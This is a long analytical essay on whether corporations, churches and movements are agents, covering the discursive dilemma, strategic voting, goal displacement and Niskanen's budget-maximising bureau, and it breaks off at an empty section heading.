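# Organisations as agents: how corporations, religions and social movements shape what their members believe

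## What it means to call an organisation an agent

People often attribute intentions and values to companies, churches and political movements, saying for example that Microsoft intends to raise its profits or that the Catholic Church holds certain values. Some philosophers and social scientists think such statements are literally true of well-organised groups. A few writers add that if an organisation has goals, one of them may be for its members to see certain questions in a certain way. Much of the evidence on this comes from researchers who never call an organisation an agent, such as sociologists, economists and psychologists who study risk.

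The operator of a nuclear power station benefits if its staff believe the plant is safe, because people who believe this are easier to recruit, less likely to leave and more convincing when a neighbour asks. Staff do seem to believe it. *Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel* reports a survey of 428 employees at one plant, which reused questions from earlier surveys of lay people and industrial workers. The employees rated nuclear plants as safer than the general public did, and thought a serious accident was less likely.

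The operator's staff hold a belief that benefits the operator, but it is much less clear whether the benefit helps explain why they hold it. People who work at a reactor know more about reactors than most people do, and they may simply be right. It is also unclear what it would mean for the operator, as distinct from its managers, to want its staff to believe anything.

### Three conditions and a test

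In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List sets three conditions for being an agent. An agent needs representational states, which function as beliefs about what the world is like. It needs motivational states, which function as desires about what the world should be like. And it must be able to act on its surroundings to get what it wants, given what it believes. In List's example, he goes to the kitchen because he wants tea and believes there is some there.

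The definition doesn't require a brain, so a power company could meet it through documents and procedures. Its representational states would include its demand forecasts and the safety analysis it files with the regulator. Its motivational states would be the targets and budgets its board has adopted. It would act when staff following those documents order fuel or shut down a turbine. None of this has to match what any employee privately thinks, and a group's official judgment can even contradict the view of most of the people who voted on it.

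List counts firms, courts, universities, churches and states as agents in this sense. The pedestrians on a street don't qualify, because ascribing a shared mind to them wouldn't explain anything. Cooperation isn't enough either, even with shared intentions. When workers strike or villagers jointly provide a public good, List regards only the individuals as agents. By this standard, a social movement with a headquarters, officers and a budget probably qualifies, while a loose wave of protest may not. A group whose members quarrel can still be an agent, as long as an observer needs to treat it as one to explain what it does overall.

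The usual test of whether something is an agent comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which describes several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out the thing's physical makeup and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one ignores that makeup and assumes the thing will do what it was designed to do, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. Dennett holds that if this last strategy reliably predicts much of a thing's behaviour, the thing really is a believer.

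Attributing beliefs and desires to a chess computer helps predict its moves. A player might reason that it won't take a knight because it knows it could then lose a rook and doesn't want to. Such reasoning can narrow dozens of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen, even if the player has no idea how the program works. Attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern in Dennett's lecture room adds no predictive power. One can say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put, but Dennett chose that belief and desire to fit what everyone already knew.

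Large firms look more like the chess computer. Suppose an outsider knows only that a power company owns a profitable reactor and that its licence expires in three years. The outsider can predict that the company will apply for renewal, use a team of lawyers and spend money on inspections, without knowing any employee's name. The prediction would still hold if half the staff left.

Daniel Dennett pointed out that we could say a lectern stays still because it wants to, but that this wouldn't help us predict its behaviour. Explaining members' beliefs by their organisation's goals can easily fail in the same way. If staff think a plant is safe, we can say the company wanted them calm, and if they think it is dangerous, we can say the company wanted them vigilant. A goal that would fit whatever the staff believed doesn't help us predict what they believe.

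Dennett and List disagree about what passing the test shows. For Dennett, being predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. List takes it as good evidence that the three conditions hold, and thinks meeting those conditions is what makes something an agent. The difference hardly matters for a big corporation, but it could matter for a borderline group whose behaviour intentional talk predicts fairly well although nothing in the group stores a belief or a goal. Even a thermostat can pass, and Dennett is willing, half in jest, to grant it about half a dozen beliefs. A company can therefore pass and still have a very rudimentary mind, and philosophers continue to argue over whether ascribing beliefs to it explains anything that facts about individuals would leave out.

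### Superagents

A superagent is an agent whose parts are themselves agents. The term comes from Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex systems of humans and AIs and explained the idea to Daniel Filan in the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Building on Dennett's intentional stance, Kulveit counts a system as an agent when it can be described briefly and efficiently in terms of beliefs and goals. "The cat is chasing the mouse" takes six words, but a physical description of the cat that conveyed the same thing would not fit in a book. Such descriptions can work at more than one level. A corporation has departments made up of people, and a social movement has members, and it can be useful to describe both the whole and the parts as wanting things.

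Kulveit is interested in how a group and its members influence each other. Voting theory already describes how members' preferences combine into a group decision. He also wants to express the group's influence on its members, which he thinks no existing mathematics does well. For example, a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal, a country wants its citizens to be more patriotic, and a cult wants its members to be more cultish. Loyalty here is an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues because it helps with other goals. A loyal workforce is cheaper to keep and needs less supervision.

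Loyalty is partly conduct, such as staying on when a competitor offers more money, but it usually involves belief too. It is hard to be loyal to a firm while thinking that its product kills people, and patriotism normally includes some opinions about the country.

Kulveit uses the cult as an example of this relation going wrong. He suggests that members lose some of their agency to the group, to the point where it can make sense to model them as slightly robotic people who carry out a strategy that benefits the whole. Yet if asked, they approve of what they are doing, and their goals have come to match the group's. People in a well-functioning family, which Kulveit offers as an example of a superagent that makes its members more capable, would presumably approve just as warmly. A member's approval therefore doesn't show whether the group has reduced that member's agency. Both examples are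 illustrations from a conversation, with no data behind them, so they clarify the idea but are not evidence for it.

### Three claims in one

Saying that an organisation has shaped its members' beliefs to suit itself involves three claims. The goal claim is that the organisation has goals. The fit claim is that certain beliefs among its members serve those goals. The origin claim is that the members hold those beliefs because the beliefs serve those goals. Each can be true or false separately, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

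Astrologers, for instance, do better business if they believe in astrology, but as a body they have no board, budget or plans, so the belief benefits a trade that is not an agent. In other cases the organisation clearly has goals, but a belief that looks convenient for it does not serve them. List recounts the loss of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company. If a relaxed view of danger led to this, that view was a disaster for the firm as well as for the passengers. The power station raises the same doubt, because staff who are sure that the plant is safe may be loyal and persuasive but may also check the valves less often.

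The origin claim, that a belief exists because it is useful to an organisation, is hard to establish because it requires a causal path from the usefulness back to the belief. Managers might foresee the benefit and set out to produce the belief. The benefit might reach members as pay or promotion and bias their thinking. Or organisations whose habits happen to produce useful beliefs might outlast the others, so that the habits persist even though nobody inside can say what they are for. Without such a path, the belief's usefulness is a coincidence, just as it is a coincidence that rain benefits umbrella sellers.

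At least two rival explanations for the nuclear staff's views don't depend on the operator's interests. The first is that people close to a plant learn more about it and worry less as a result. *Assessment of Radiation Risk Perception and Interest in Tritiated Water*, a study of people from a town near the Fukushima Daiichi plant, suggests this, citing earlier research in which plant staff and residents within five kilometres saw the least risk, while residents ten to twenty kilometres away saw the most. Some of those neighbours may well depend on the plant for income, so the pattern doesn't rule out interest as an explanation. The second is that experts may have formed their view of a risk first and then chosen their field partly because of it. *Risk perception and credibility* makes this point, which would mean that people who fear radiation are less likely to train as reactor engineers.

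A better comparison would hold expertise roughly constant and vary the employer. Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998), in *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, came close to this. They surveyed nineteen senior managers of a major British chemical company, who judged the risks of most chemicals to be quite small, lower than members of the British Toxicological Society did and far lower than a sample of the Canadian public. Toxicologists who worked in industry and government held views similar to the managers', but those in universities did not. Lack of training can't easily explain why the academics differed, since they are toxicologists too. But a chemical firm's interests can't easily explain the views of the government toxicologists, who don't work for one. The sample of managers is also very small and comes from a single firm.

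A more recent survey found a different split, with government scientists closer to academics than to industry. The University of Portsmouth's *Scientists agree chemicals can affect behaviour* (2025) describes the answers of 166 scientists in 27 countries, 97 per cent of whom agreed that contaminants can affect the behaviour of wildlife. But only 30 per cent of those in industry thought behavioural experiments were reliable, compared with 76 per cent of academics and 68 per cent of government scientists. One answer to that question could cost companies money, and Alex Ford, who led the research, suspects that this explains the gap. He may be right, but the industry group included consultants and had only about 45 people, and a single survey can't show whether scientists changed their minds after joining a company or joined because they already thought that way.

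### Belief, profession and design

All these surveys record what people profess to believe. A person's sincere beliefs are the ones they rely on when they have nobody to impress. An employee may tick "safe" when asked about the plant because a manager might see the form, and still refuse to buy a house downwind of the plant.

An organisation sometimes needs only to profess a belief, whether or not its members hold it. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of documents from the cigarette maker Philip Morris, reports that tobacco companies routinely denied through the 1980s that nicotine was addictive. An internal memo of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, gave as a reason that a company cannot defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. In October 1997, after heavy losses in court, Philip Morris conceded to a Senate committee that smoking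 is addictive "under some definitions". The next year it and three other firms agreed to pay 46 states 206 billion dollars over 25 years, and its leaders came to see advantages in admitting that smoking is addictive. Because the company's public position changed with its legal situation, one can infer almost nothing from it about what a chemist or a salesman there thought in 1985.

An organisation is better off when its members sincerely believe its position than when they merely repeat it. Members who merely repeat it need supervision and may leak secrets that contradict it, while believers have no such secrets to leak. Whistleblowers and once-secret documents did the tobacco companies great damage in the 1990s.

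The distinction is less sharp than it first appears. Dennett notes that people continually have to put vague convictions into precise words, and that in cases of self-deception there may be no fact of the matter about exactly what someone believes. An engineer who calls an accident "very unlikely" on a questionnaire may have had no such definite view before being asked. Still, clear cases at either end are common enough to make the distinction useful.

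Deliberate persuasion also differs from effects that nobody planned. In 1999 Philip Morris launched a programme known internally as PM21. *Soda and Tobacco Industry Corporate Social Responsibility Campaigns* quotes the company's confidential description of it as an effort to change how the public saw Philip Morris and to improve attitudes towards "the company and the people who work for it". The programme was aimed at the public, but a firm can use the same methods on its own staff. The origin claim is easy to establish here, because someone wrote down the benefit before paying for the advertisements. The word superagent adds little, because the intentions of a few executives would be enough to explain the programme. By contrast, the career choices that Sjöberg describes could fill a power station with sincere believers in nuclear safety even if no manager had ever thought about it.

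The ideas that organisations shape belief by design and that they do so without anyone planning it both have a long history. Thomas Hobbes described the first in *Leviathan* (1651), where he pictured the state as an artificial man with the sovereign power as its soul. He held that the sovereign must judge which doctrines may be taught, because people's actions follow from their opinions. Émile Durkheim described the second in *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912). He argued that the power worshippers feel above them is real, that it is the power of their own society, and that their gatherings renew it. On his account, the worshippers are sincere and nobody had to plan what they came to believe.

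## How a group can reach a judgment that most of its members reject

When a group votes on questions that bear on one another, it can end up with a position that most of its members reject, and under some arrangements one that every member rejects. A power company could therefore state that its reactor is safe even though most of its managers disagree, so a company's beliefs can be more than a summary of what the people in it believe.

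### Three votes that don't fit together

Imagine that the safety committee of a power station has three members, A, B and C, who must vote on three statements:

- p: a certain coolant pipe has a crack in it.
- If p then q: if the pipe has a crack, the station should shut the reactor down.
- q: the station should shut the reactor down.

A accepts all three. B agrees that the pipe has a crack but thinks the reactor can run safely with it, so B opposes a shutdown. C thinks a crack would call for a shutdown but doesn't see one in the scans, so C opposes a shutdown too.

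| | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | True | True | True |
| B | True | False | False |
| C | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

Each committee member's views are consistent, but the majority view is that the pipe has a crack, that a crack calls for a shutdown, and that the station should not shut down. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges, and they call it the doctrinal paradox.

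The clash occurs only when opinions split in a particular way, but it isn't a freak case. Pettit often uses the simpler statements p, q, and "p and q". A consistent person can answer those in four ways, so three people can combine their answers in 64 ways, and 6 of the 64 give an inconsistent majority. Colleagues don't pick their opinions at random, so this count doesn't measure how often real committees run into the problem.

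The safety committee has to overrule one of its three majorities, and it could adopt a standing procedure for doing so. Under the premise-based procedure, the members vote on p and on "if p then q", and the committee accepts whatever follows. Both premises pass by two votes to one, so the station shuts down, although two of the three members oppose it. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the members vote directly on q. With the same opinions, they reject it by two votes to one, and the station keeps running.

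In *Groups as fictional agents* (2023), the philosopher Lars Moen notes that the conclusion-based procedure is more efficient, while the premise-based one may be better at reaching decisions for sound reasons. Voting only on the conclusion also doesn't settle which premise the committee rejects. If a regulator asked why the reactor was still running, B would say that the crack is harmless, and C would say that there is no crack.

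### What List and Pettit proved

A cleverer voting rule won't solve the problem. Christian List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2002) that, for connected statements like these, no rule can meet all of the following conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of views the members might hold, as long as each member's own views are complete and consistent.
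- Anonymity: all members' votes have equal weight, so if two members swapped ballots the result would stay the same.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a statement depends only on the votes on that statement, and it depends on them in the same way for every statement.
- Collective rationality: the group reaches a verdict on every statement, and its verdicts are consistent.

The safety committee shows why changing the size of the required majority doesn't help. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of votes counts, and that the same number must be enough for every statement. If two votes are enough, the committee accepts p and "if p then q", but also "not q", which two members support. If all three votes are needed, the committee accepts neither p nor its denial, so it has no view on whether the pipe has a crack. List and Pettit's proof also covers more unusual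 rules. They compare the result with Kenneth Arrow's theorem about the difficulty of combining people's rankings of several options into one group ranking.

A group can still be consistent if it gives up one of the theorem's conditions. The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because the group's verdict on q depends on votes about other statements. A committee that lets its chair decide everything gives up anonymity, and one that stays silent on awkward questions gives up completeness.

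The problem also disappears if certain combinations of views happen not to occur among the members, as List (2002) showed in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*. Roughly, the members must line up along a single dimension, for example from most to least cautious. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. B and C break this pattern because they oppose the shutdown for conflicting reasons.

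So the theorem rules out a group that is always consistent and whose position on each question simply follows its members' votes on that question. Thomas Hobbes had assumed that a group could adopt the views of its majority. Pettit objects that the majority's views on different questions may be inconsistent with one another.

### From the theorem to a group mind

List and Pettit take this as evidence that some groups have minds of their own. An agent needs reasonably consistent beliefs to act on. A group can't guarantee consistency by copying the majority view on each question, so it will sometimes hold a view that most members reject, and it would be odd to call that view the members' own. An observer also can't work out the group's view from the members' opinions alone, since the opinions of A, B and C lead to a shutdown under one procedure and not under the other. In their book *Group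 Agency* (2011), List and Pettit conclude that such a group has a "surprising degree of autonomy". They think explaining its behaviour through its members is like explaining a person's behaviour through neurons.

In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), Pettit describes a less mechanical procedure, in which members take a straw vote on each issue as it comes up and check the result against what they have already decided. They adopt the result provisionally if it is consistent with their earlier decisions; otherwise, they identify the votes that conflict and discuss which to give up. The safety committee would accept p, accept "if p then q", and then stop when a majority voted against q. It could shut the reactor down, decide that the pipe is sound after all, or decide that such cracks are harmless. The members' votes don't determine which of these it chooses, which is why Pettit says that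 a group has to make up its mind as it goes along. If no one gives way, the group has failed to act as one agent and may have to dissolve.

The gap between a group and its members can be wider still if different people answer different questions. Moen's *Redundant Group Agency* borrows an example from Franz Dietrich and List, adapted here to the power station. Suppose the inspectors decide whether the pipe has a crack, and the staff who write the operating rules decide whether a crack calls for a shutdown. Every inspector thinks the pipe has a crack but that a crack doesn't call for a shutdown. Every rule-writer thinks a crack would call for a shutdown but that the pipe is sound. Nobody in either department wants a shutdown, yet the station's two official findings together require one. Moen calls this a very special case. The exact pattern is probably rare, but large organisations routinely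 divide questions among departments.

Most corporate decisions don't come from a ballot. The philosopher Peter French explained them in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979), long before List and Pettit's theorem. He argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules for recognising when a decision counts as the corporation's own. The chart sets out the posts and who answers to whom. The rules cover both the procedure for deciding and the company's basic policies.

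French imagined three executives deciding whether Gulf Oil should join a uranium cartel, after reading reports from staff below them. On French's account, if they vote to join, follow the company's procedure and keep to its established policy, Gulf Oil has joined the cartel for its own reasons. An executive who voted yes to please a friend would have a private reason, which would not be one of the company's. The safety committee needs a similar structure to settle which procedure it uses and whose signature makes the result the station's position. Without one, the station would have no position, even though each of the three engineers had three opinions.

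### Moen's objection

Moen accepts the theorem but denies that it shows that groups have minds. He starts from Dennett's principle that we should ascribe no more intelligence or rationality to a thing than we need to explain its behaviour. If the members' beliefs and desires are enough to explain what a group does, we shouldn't ascribe a mind to the group as well. Moen argues that they are enough, because members control the outcome in two ways that List and Pettit overlook.

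One factor is who sets the agenda. Suppose B does. If B mainly wants the reactor to keep running, B can put only q to the vote, and A will lose. If B cares more about getting the crack on record, B can put all three statements to the vote and use the premise-based procedure, so that the station acknowledges the crack and shuts down. B could even choose different premises, such as a claim about faulty generators that most members reject, so that the station keeps running for consistent reasons. In each case, Moen says, we can understand the outcome as the work of whoever set the agenda.

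The other is strategic voting. Suppose B has no say over the agenda and the committee must use the premise-based procedure. B still believes the pipe has a crack, but reports p as false.

| | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | True | True | True |
| B | False (believes it true) | False | False |
| C | False | True | False |
| Majority | False | True | False |

Now p fails by two votes to one, so q no longer follows and the reactor keeps running. The majority votes are consistent, so an outsider reading the minutes would see nothing wrong. C could also have blocked the shutdown by voting against "if p then q". In Moen's version both B and C misreport their views, but one misreport is enough to block the shutdown. The example requires reading "if p then q" as a rule about what a crack would require, which B can reject while denying that there is a crack. In textbook logic a conditional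 counts as true whenever its first half is false, so B's ballot would contradict itself.

Moen infers from two cases that the members' preferences, not the procedure, determine the result. If B and C care most about the conclusion, they will block the shutdown under either procedure, by lying about a premise when the committee votes on premises and voting honestly when it votes on the conclusion. If instead B cares most about p and C about "if p then q", the shutdown goes ahead under either procedure. They vote honestly on the premises, and when the committee votes on the conclusion they support q, so that the group's position will include the premise each of them cares about.

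Such opportunities for manipulation are almost impossible to eliminate. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when there are at least three possible outcomes, any voting rule other than dictatorship can be manipulated. Dietrich and List later proved a similar result for votes on connected statements. Pettit's straw votes and discussion don't solve the problem, since people can lie in discussions as well as on ballots. In any case, Moen says, the reasoning in a discussion takes place in the members' own minds.

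Strategic votes can also leave a group denying something that all its members believe. Moen describes a political party with three members, who all believe that greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them don't want the party to support cuts in emissions, so they vote that emissions don't cause warming, and this becomes the party's official view. List and Pettit describe another way this can happen. If every member expects the others to vote against a proposition and slightly prefers to conform, everyone may vote against it while privately believing it.

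Moen thinks such cases undermine the use of the intentional stance towards groups. An observer who treats the party as a rational agent will wrongly expect it to believe what the evidence plainly supports. When an individual is wrong, we can usually find a reason, such as that the truth was hard to discover. But the party's members already knew the truth and chose not to report it. Only their motives explain the party's view, so Moen concludes that group agency is at most a useful fiction.

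### What survives

List and Pettit were aware of strategic voting, and their answer is to design the group so that members have no reason to lie. As Moen reports, they show that this works if the group treats each statement independently of the others and extra votes for a statement never turn its acceptance into a rejection. But a group that uses the premise-based procedure to stay consistent does not treat q independently of the premises. Members still have no reason to lie if each of them cares only about the premises, but List and Pettit can't assume that.

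Their other suggestion is to persuade members to care more about the premises and less about the conclusion. They admit it is hard to see how a group could do this. The group could also trust its members' votes only after influencing what they care about. That is close to the influence Kulveit had in mind when he spoke of corporations wanting loyal employees, except that here the group would need it just to form reliable judgments.

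This reply seems weak to me as a defence of List and Pettit, but Moen's case has gaps of its own.

Moen often infers the members' preferences from the result. If the station shuts down, B must have cared most about the crack, and if it doesn't, B must have cared most about keeping the reactor running. Like the lectern's wish to stay put, this explanation fits either outcome, so the outcome can't test it. A test would require separate evidence of what B wanted, such as emails from before the vote.

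The claim that preferences rather than procedures determine the result also depends on B and C having the same kind of preference. Suppose B cares most about getting the crack on record, while C cares most about keeping the reactor running. Under the premise-based procedure, C votes against "if p then q" and the reactor keeps running. Under the conclusion-based procedure, B supports q in order to secure p, and the station shuts down. The procedures again lead to opposite verdicts, each the reverse of what honest voting would have produced. Moen could reply that the procedure is part of the environment in which the members act, as he describes it. But then explaining what the group did requires knowing both the members' preferences and the group's rules.

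To control the result, a member also has to predict what the others will contribute. On a committee of three, B can guess how A and C will vote. Steering the result is much harder for an inspector whose report goes to another department, which will combine it months later with findings the inspector has never seen. The inspector could still lie, but may not know which lie would help. The organisation may then end up with a position that nobody intended.

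The intentional stance fails less clearly in the case of the party that denies global warming than Moen suggests. An outsider who knew only that the party opposed emission cuts might well have predicted the denial, just as one could have predicted that tobacco companies facing lawsuits would deny that nicotine was addictive. The prediction fails only if one assumes that an official statement must express the group's sincere beliefs.

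Moen's objection doesn't affect the theorem, or the modest claim that a group can have a position that no one could work out from its members' opinions alone. The case for going further and saying that the group has a mind is much weaker. A spreadsheet could apply the premise-based procedure, and when a committee's votes clash, the people on it are the ones who notice. List argues separately that group-level explanations can still be indispensable, while the philosopher Kirk Ludwig holds that only individuals are agents, and the dilemma alone can't settle that dispute.

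### Acting on the group's position

Suppose the committee uses the premise-based procedure, everyone votes honestly, and the station announces a shutdown. B has to write the notice to the regulator and C has to explain the decision to the staff, though both think the reactor should keep running. The notice states that the pipe has a crack and that such a crack calls for a shutdown. Only A believes both claims, since C denies the first and B denies the second.

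Pettit's account of group agency explains why B and C would go along with this. A group can act only if its members acquiesce, meaning that they do what their roles require and accept that others will do the same. They must do this intentionally, at least in the sense of knowing that their work contributes to what the group does, but they need not do it voluntarily. Pettit's example is workers who take a job with a corporation because the alternative is starvation. By acquiescing, members give the group's official voice authority over what they do in its name, unless they leave or revolt.

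The group can't easily take its position back, either. A person who fails to act on a belief they claimed to have can say they were mistaken about their own mind. *Five elements of group agency* argues that a group can't use this excuse, because its official statement is what makes the position its own. By making a promise, it can also give up the excuse of having changed its mind. Once the station has promised the regulator a shutdown, contractors and grid operators will plan around it. If B then rings the regulator to say the crack is harmless, B undermines a commitment that others rely on.

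These positions also remain in force after the people who voted on them leave. Pettit requires a group agent to be able to revise its attitudes in an orderly way even as its members change. An engineer who joins the station a year later will have to apply the rule that cracks call for shutdowns, and perhaps defend it to an inspector, despite never having voted on it. Pettit's condition concerns what members do, so the new engineer can meet it while privately agreeing with B that the reactor would have been safe to run.

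## How organisations come to pursue survival, growth and loyalty

People start power companies to sell electricity and churches to worship in. Hardly anyone starts an organisation just to have it exist, yet many organisations behave as though survival, growth and their members' loyalty were goals. Sociologists have mostly explained this by changes in what an organisation's officials care about. Economists have pointed to managers' private interests, or to competition, which eliminates organisations that can't cover their costs. In all of these explanations, an organisation can come to pursue survival without anyone choosing it as a goal.

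### Means that become ends

In goal displacement, an organisation comes to pursue its means, or its own survival, instead of its stated purpose. In *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton explained how this happens in a government office. An office that handles thousands of cases needs its officials to behave predictably, so it teaches them to follow rules. As a safety margin, it instils more devotion to the rules than the work requires, much as an engineer builds a bridge to carry more than the expected load. The officials come to value the rules for their own sake. When they meet a case the rules weren't designed for, they apply the rules anyway and defeat the purpose behind them.

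Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen wanted American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. The Department of Labor ruled that the expedition had interrupted his residence, even though he had travelled on a ship flying the American flag to a region the United States claimed. The naturalisation bureau said it had no authority to treat the expedition's base as American soil.

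Careers strengthen the attachment. Officials who can expect a pension and promotion by seniority adapt their thoughts and feelings to that prospect, and because they hardly compete with one another, they tend to unite against outsiders. Merton cites a report that officials who felt slighted by a newly elected superior would withhold information from him, or bring him more documents than he could sign. But he thinks self-interest explains only part of this. Officials also take pride in their craft and resist changes that others impose on it, so an official who defends the office against reform may be sincere. Merton supports this with anecdotes, which illustrate the process but can't show how common it is.

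In *Oligarchy*, an abridgement of a book he first published in 1911, Robert Michels (1966) described how people become attached to the organisation itself, rather than to its rules as Merton's officials do. His main case was the German Social Democratic Party, a socialist party to which he had belonged. Ten thousand members can't meet to settle every question, so they elect delegates. At first the members control their delegates closely. In the early Italian farm workers' leagues, a representative needed a written authority signed by every member before negotiating over wages. As the work grows, delegates need to know law and bookkeeping, so the party starts to train and pay them, and they come to make their living from holding office. Of 141 students at the party's school in Berlin, 52 already worked for the labour movement and 49 found posts in it when the course ended. The other 40 had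 to go back to manual labour, and Michels noticed that people in their position tended to resent the party.

Socialists also had a principled reason to protect the party. They saw organisation as the only means of achieving socialism, so they came to think of it as containing the revolution, and would rather give up internal democracy than weaken it. A paid official who advised against a risky strike was protecting both his salary and, as he saw it, socialism. He might not have been able to tell which mattered more to him. Michels concluded that organisation makes even the most revolutionary party conservative.

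Michels called this a law, a much stronger claim than evidence from one party can support. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) criticises him but accepts that professional functionaries at least tend to dominate large parties. It adds that workers who become full-time politicians typically stop being working class. This tendency is enough to explain why a party might start to put its own safety first.

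In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick described an organisation that gave up part of its purpose to protect itself. Congress had set up the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region, and hostile local interests could have crippled it. The authority therefore ran much of its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the established farmers' organisations. Selznick called this co-optation, by which he meant bringing outsiders into an organisation's policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence. The new partners mostly served better-off farmers, and the authority ended up taking their side against other federal agencies that were trying to help poor farmers.

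*Desperately Seeking Selznick* tested part of this account on five years of performance data from 500 organisations. It reports that an organisation's network partners can bias its work towards its more advantaged clients. This supports Selznick's view of the downsides of co-optation, though performance data can't show that organisations accept them in order to survive.

### The March of Dimes

If an organisation has displaced its original goal, the change should be easiest to see once it has achieved that goal. Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, and Americans came to know it by the name of its fund-raising campaign, the March of Dimes. The foundation built a national network of volunteer-run local chapters, paid for patients' care and financed Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine. In April 1955 the scientists who had run the trial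 declared the vaccine safe and effective.

The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers in these years. His book *The Volunteers* came out in 1957, when the disease was declining rapidly and the foundation had not yet announced what it would do next. Sills thought it was well placed to take up a new purpose. In 1958 its leaders announced that it would turn to birth defects and arthritis. The foundation, now called the March of Dimes, still raises money for the health of mothers and babies.

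Someone who cared only about children's health might have made the same decision, though writers on organisations often present it as the foundation putting survival ahead of its purpose. The foundation had a rare national network of volunteers who knew how to raise money, and breaking it up would have wasted it. To tell the two motives apart, one would need to know whether the leaders seriously considered closing the foundation or handing its chapters to another charity.

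Some organisations close when they succeed. The American Anti-Slavery Society dissolved in 1870, after the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote on grounds of race. William Lloyd Garrison had wanted to dissolve it five years earlier, when slavery was ending, but most members sided with Wendell Phillips, who argued that freed people without the vote were not yet free. His argument kept the society going, but it was also reasonable. Societies that close leave fewer officials and archives, so the well-known cases probably overstate how often organisations outlive their purpose.

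### The budget-maximising bureau

Managers may also want an organisation to grow for reasons of their own. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, the economist William Niskanen (1968) assumed that the head of a government bureau tries to get the largest possible budget. Welfare economists in the 1960s usually assumed that officials selflessly corrected market failures, according to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013). Niskanen argued that salary, power, reputation and even ease of management all increase with the budget. So does the ability to make changes in the public interest, so an idealist would want a big budget too.

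A bureau offers the legislature a whole programme for a total budget, to take or leave, rather than selling its output by the unit. The legislature knows what each level of output is worth to it, but only the bureau knows the costs. Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that the bureau in this model can therefore exaggerate the cost of any smaller programme.

In Niskanen's worked example, the bureau produces Q units, and an extra unit is worth 200 − Q. The first units are worth almost 200 each and the 200th is worth nothing. Adding up these values gives the largest budget the legislature would grant:

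B = 200Q − Q²/2

The lowest possible total cost of producing Q units is:

TC = 75Q + Q²/4

A competitive industry facing the same conditions would produce 100 units, which are worth 15,000 and cost 10,000, so the public gains 5,000. The bureau expands until its budget only just covers its costs, at about 167 units and a budget of about 19,400. At that point an extra unit is worth 33 and costs 158, and the losses on the later units have cancelled out the public's whole gain. An auditor would find no waste, because the bureau produces its output as cheaply as it can, even though it produces far too much.

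The result depends heavily on what the head of the bureau wants. Niskanen changed his mind about this in 1975. According to adambrown.info's *Niskanen Bureaucrats and Politicians*, he came to believe that officials care about the discretionary budget, which is what remains after paying the cost of the output (B − TC). In the worked example, this is largest at about 83 units, where the bureau would have roughly 5,200 to spend on extra staff or pleasant offices. The same bureau would therefore produce less than the competitive industry, whereas in the original model it produced two-thirds more.

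Niskanen's model also depends on the legislature being easy to fool. Miller and Moe, in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, questioned the assumption that a bureau can impose the budget and output it likes best. A legislature that found out the true costs could insist on 100 units. The model therefore gives a reason to expect pressure for growth where managers gain from size and outsiders can't check the costs. Even there, the managers are the ones who want growth, and calling the bureau an agent adds nothing to the explanation.

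### Survivors without a plan

What managers want may hardly matter in a competitive market. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) pointed out that firms face too much uncertainty to know which action would bring the most profit. But profitable firms survive while loss-making ones disappear, whatever their owners intended. He illustrated this with an extreme case in which firms act at random, without foresight or motive.

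Essential Scholars (2023) illustrate the argument with drivers leaving Chicago by many roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Only the drivers on that road get far. Someone who met them several hundred miles away might conclude that they had all planned their route carefully, when some had been lucky. Similarly, Manne and Zywicki (2014) argue in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* that economists can model firms as profit-maximisers even though firms don't and can't work that way.

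The argument could extend to loyalty. Suppose firms differ by accident in how devoted their staff are, and devoted staff cost less to employ. After a few recessions, the surviving firms' staff will be more devoted on average, even if no manager tried to inspire devotion. This is one way a belief's usefulness could help explain why people in an organisation hold it.

Selection works only if useful habits last. The economist Sidney Winter objected that Alchian had not explained how successful behaviour persists or spreads. A firm that made money by luck this year has no habit that will make money next year, and other firms can't easily learn from a success that nobody intended. Winter also noted that selection is weak where competition is weak. A government bureau can lose money for decades if the legislature keeps funding it, and a charity needs donors more than profits. Religious groups compete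 for members, which may select for different habits.

Selection by profit also doesn't always favour survival. An owner can sometimes profit most by selling a firm to a rival that will close it.

### Different goals, the same means

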